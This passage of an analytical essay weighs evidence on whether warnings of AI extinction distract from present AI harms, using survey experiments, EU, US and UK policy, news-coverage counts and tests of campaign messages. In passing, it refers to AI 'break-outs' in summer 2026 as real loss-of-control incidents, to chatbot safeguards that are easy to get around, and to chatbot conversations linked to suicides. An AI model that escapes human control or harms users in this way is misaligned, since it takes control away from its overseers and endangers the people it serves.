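| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
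| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the headlines had distracted people, these numbers should be negative. Six of the seven are positive, though only one of those is clearly different from zero. The seventh is a drop of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of present harms, which narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The drop didn't recur in the third experiment, where the unadjusted p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4 points. A large drop is therefore unlikely, at least among Americans. Half of the people in the second experiment were British, which might partly explain the difference.

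In the third experiment, all four groups thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential catastrophe, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd because extinction would presumably be much worse than biased software. A scale that stops at 10 may leave no room for people who give misinformation an 8 or a 9 to rate extinction much higher.

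The experiments are a fairly weak test of what years of warnings might do. Five headlines raised concern about extinction by only about a quarter of a point, and such a small rise would probably not displace much concern about other things. Participants answered straight after reading, and they could rate everything highly, whereas a voter with one vote or a donor with a fixed budget has to choose.

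In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further and treats the result as refuting the charge that extinction warnings distract from present problems. The post also complains that Hoes called the extinction scenarios "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result. Her phrase is a mild reason to trust the result, because it suggests she had no wish to vindicate people who fear extinction.

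The post's title makes the stronger claim that worrying about one danger makes people worry more about the other, rather than merely not distracting them from it. The 0.18-point rise in the first experiment fits this claim, but the third experiment supported it only weakly.

### Agendas, money and law

Hoes and Gilardi measured what individuals think, but the critics are mostly concerned with institutions. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, accept the experiments as evidence against the claim that warnings of extinction distract individuals. They leave open whether the warnings affect public agendas, funding, the choice of experts and the attention of regulators.

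Whether warnings of extinction distract from other AI risks depends on whether they increase the total attention to AI or only divide it differently, and a survey can't show which. Suppose a parliamentary committee has ten days for hearings on AI and gives four of them to extinction. Discrimination, fraud and everything else must share the other six, even if every member is as worried about them as before. But if the warnings persuade parliament to hold twenty days of hearings, with four still on extinction, the other subjects get sixteen.

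In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the experts' sentence about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) cites the speech as an example of how the idea of catastrophic AI is already shaping policy and creating "political lock-in effects". The paper also notes that in 2024 the Commission appointed Yoshua Bengio to chair a working group on a code of practice for general-purpose AI. It reports that critics think the subject uses up intellectual, regulatory and material resources that would do more good elsewhere.

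European law, though, shows little sign that warnings of extinction distracted legislators from present harms. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before the extinction statement, and the Parliament adopted it six months after von der Leyen's speech. Most of it covers present uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applicants. During the negotiations legislators added duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, perhaps partly out of fear of catastrophe. But the code of practice that Bengio worked on has chapters on copyright and transparency as well as on safety.

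California is a similar case. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement, helped draft SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests for advanced models and made companies liable for catastrophic harm. Bareis and colleagues report that critics said such proposals steered American policy towards speculative threats. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and signed several others against deepfakes. The argument over catastrophe evidently hadn't stopped California from legislating on a present harm, though we can't know what else its legislators would have done with the time spent on SB 1047.

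Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, looked for the influence of risk narratives in several countries. They compared three manifestos, each standing for one camp:

- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute fears extinction and wants an international "off switch" for AI development.
- The investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed AI up and regards regulation as an obstacle to progress.
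- The Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, opposes systems that harm marginalised communities and defends the choice not to build them.

Oldenburg and Papyshev think all three camps treat the future as largely fixed unless people adopt their remedy, and that this narrows the range of policies governments consider. They also looked for similar thinking in policy. President Biden's 2023 executive order, for example, singled out models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, as though more computing power always meant more danger. They describe the EU's AI Act as closer to the concerns of people who study present harms.

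This evidence shows resemblance more than influence. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they don't know whether the ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other route. Biden's order may also have based its threshold on computing power because regulators can measure that much more easily than danger. One manifesto also can't represent the views of a whole camp.

American policy since then is hard to reconcile with the idea that warnings of catastrophe lock in policy. In January 2025, within days of taking office, Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order and issued one called "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". Bareis and colleagues nevertheless cite the ties between Andreessen, the investor Peter Thiel and Vice President JD Vance as examples of extinction fears entering American policymaking. This seems to be a mistake in Andreessen's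 case, because his manifesto dismisses such fears.

The idea of lock-in may fit the promoters of AI better. Oldenburg and Papyshev recount an earlier study by Bareis and Christian Katzenbach of AI strategies in China, the United States, France and Germany. In that study, governments described AI as inevitable and invested in it, then needed to earn returns and keep their promises. A government that has paid for data centres has a reason to keep believing in AI, whatever its view of extinction risk.

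Britain is the critics' best example. Price notes that the subject had reached 10 Downing Street before the government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Britain then set up a state institute for testing advanced models. It also closed its data ethics advisory board in 2023, and someone who thinks warnings of extinction are a distraction could see the institute as the board's replacement. But the closure may have had nothing to do with extinction, and Oldenburg and Papyshev note that the institute, now called the AI Security Institute, also works on misuse, bias and societal resilience.

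To settle the matter, researchers would have to compare budgets, staff and hearings before and after the 2023 warnings, and estimate what governments would have done without the warnings. That would be difficult because ChatGPT drew attention to every kind of AI risk at about the same time.

### Which risks does the news cover?

A count of the risks in news articles should show whether extinction has crowded out present harms in the press. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) made such a count for six countries in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, using 31,252 English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024. They had the language model GPT-4o pick out every negative effect of AI and sort the effects into seven categories. It found 36,793 effects in 12,385 articles, and its sorting agreed well with the researchers' own on a sample of 300.

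These are the shares of articles that mentioned four of the categories. One article could mention several.

| Country | Economic, social and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
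| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |

Coverage of extinction mostly falls into a fifth category, the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. This category's share was highest in Israel (21.4%) and the United States (20.0%). Even these figures overstate the coverage of extinction, because the category also includes ordinary failures, such as a chatbot whose safeguards are easy to get around. Within the category, left-leaning American outlets tended to write about that kind of weakness, while right-leaning ones wrote more about machines that might annihilate humanity.

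Right-wing outlets also covered discrimination in more of their articles (36.1%) than left-wing outlets did (24.9%), but they often meant something different by it. They complained that chatbots were biased against conservatives, or that Google's Gemini drew America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminates against applicants of colour. Heavy coverage of a category therefore doesn't show that outlets agree on who is being harmed.

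The sample leaves out many of the most influential newspapers because Allaham and colleagues could only use articles that were free to read, and nearly two thirds of the articles were American. But the gaps between coverage of extinction and coverage of other AI risks are wide enough that talk of extinction is unlikely to have dominated in any of the six countries.

Most coverage of generative AI isn't about risk. *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva and colleagues, 2025), a report for the European Parliament, analysed 293,729 articles from mainstream outlets between January 2022 and July 2025, using software to classify the tone of each. Positive articles were the largest group throughout, and less than 30% of articles were negative. The most common frames were economic questions and policy proposals.

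Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues contrast this with 4,813 articles from "unverified" outlets, which fact-checkers had linked to false information. They describe these articles as more alarmist and more likely to forecast catastrophe, though most had a neutral tone. The distinction between the two groups is not very clear, since the report's example of an unverified article about human extinction comes from the website of *The Nation*, an established American magazine.

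The report's search terms also favour business news. An article had to contain a phrase such as "generative AI" or "large language model" in its title or opening lines, and such phrases are common in stories about new products and start-ups. An article titled "Could superintelligence kill us all?" might have been left out.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, argues that the media have helped to spread a panic by giving people who predict doom too much room and too little scrutiny. If she means that most news about AI is frightening, these figures contradict her claim. But she could be right about the coverage that is frightening. Hoes and Gilardi cite research on British headlines in which alarmist coverage often took up themes of existential risk. The figures also give each article the same weight, though a single front page about extinction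 may make a stronger impression than fifty cheerful reports about software.

João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied coverage of AI in the *New York Times*, *De Volkskrant* in the Netherlands and *Folha de S.Paulo* in Brazil. According to the University of Manchester, they call the most typical attitude "open-ended technological inevitability", meaning that AI will transform society whatever anyone does, but nobody knows how. They found neither simple hype nor simple panic in the coverage. All three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change.

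An article can be critical of AI and still make superintelligence sound inevitable. For example, a reporter might ask who will control superintelligence without asking whether anyone should build it. Magalhães thinks journalists have served the interests of large technology companies in this way, and should have given more space to people who want to resist the technology. His complaint only partly applies to warnings of extinction, because saying that superintelligence is coming and might kill us makes it sound inevitable, but demanding a ban on it doesn't.

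### Does it matter who gives the warning?

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that tries to raise public awareness of extinction risks, tested seven news items on 350 Americans in April 2023, with 50 people assigned to each item. Before and after reading or watching their item, participants named three events that could cause human extinction within a century, estimated the chance of extinction and rated their concern about AI from 0 to 10.

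After reading a piece in *The Economist*, 52% of people showed more awareness of AI as a possible cause of extinction, for instance by naming it when they hadn't before. The figure was 48% for items from CNN and CNBC and for an essay in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, and about 30% for two items from Fox News. More than 80% of participants had some trust in the first four outlets, compared with 55 to 62% for Fox News. The Observatory concludes that warnings from reputable sources work better.

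However, the study had no comparison group. People who have just read that AI might cause extinction will naturally think of AI when asked again what might cause it, even if they don't believe the claim. Chance could also explain the 18-point gap between 48% and 30%, because with 50 people per item, the margin of error for that gap is about 19 percentage points.

The Observatory also suggests that well-known people and professors made some items more effective. But each item also had its own outlet, length and argument, so the effect of the speaker can't be separated from theirs. Yudkowsky's essay raised the average estimate of the chance of extinction by 11 percentage points, the most of any item. Another essay in *Time*, by Roman Yampolskiy and the Observatory's director, Otto Barten, raised it by about 4, although Yampolskiy is a university professor and Yudkowsky isn't. Perhaps readers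 found Yudkowsky more convincing, or his essay was more frightening.

To measure the effect of the speaker, researchers would have to give everyone the same text and change only the name on it. They might attribute a warning that AI could escape human control to Hinton, an AI company's chief executive or a schoolteacher. Any difference in how readers responded would then be due to the name.

Distrust of AI companies is a reason to expect people to respond differently to a warning of extinction depending on who gives it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report a survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. In June 2025, 42% thought that AI developers don't have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought that they do. This distrust might make people ignore a chief executive who warns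 of extinction, or it might make them take the warning more seriously, since a warning against one's own product can sound like an admission. The question was only about developers, so it doesn't show whether people would rather hear from scientists, campaigners or officials.

### Can fear of extinction build a movement?

Trippenbach and colleagues work for campaign and policy organisations and think the danger of extinction is real. They nevertheless argue that warning people about it is a poor way to get them to demand regulation. They give three psychological reasons:

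- People avoid reminders of their own death, and tend to cling to what they already believe when they get one.
- People underestimate exponential growth, so an account of AI that rapidly improves itself seems unrealistic to them.
- People engage more easily with things they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

Nuclear war looks like a counterexample. It is terrifying and had never happened on a large scale, yet the 1983 television film *The Day After* helped to mobilise people against it. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many viewers remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. The reply is reasonable, but it greatly weakens the first reason. If people thinking about their own deaths could still build a movement against nuclear weapons, fear of death can't be the main obstacle.

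The psychological research they cite is mostly about other subjects, so they also ran their own test. In October 2025 they asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages.

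Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest appeal, mainly to Trump voters and the oldest people. Those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues say in their summary that existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in their detailed results it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

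This method only ranks messages against one another, so one of the 18 would come last even if all of them would persuade somebody to sign a petition. The result therefore doesn't show that warnings of extinction put people off, and it doesn't contradict the Observatory's finding that news about extinction makes people more concerned. The ranking also depends on how good each message was. A single message about an AI therapist lowered the ranking of the whole mental health theme, and with only three messages per theme, a better sentence about extinction might have raised the extinction theme's position.

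Their evidence from internet searches is also suggestive. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the open letters and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on young people who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. These reports evidently did more to interest people in regulation than letters signed by hundreds of eminent people. However, people can support a policy without searching for it, and in several polls about 60% said they were concerned about losing control of AI.

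The test also came before the break-outs of summer 2026. Loss of control may feel less abstract now that people can read about real incidents, so warnings of extinction might do better in a new test.

It is also uncertain whether the winning messages would lead to action, because nobody in the test had to sign or send anything. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility.
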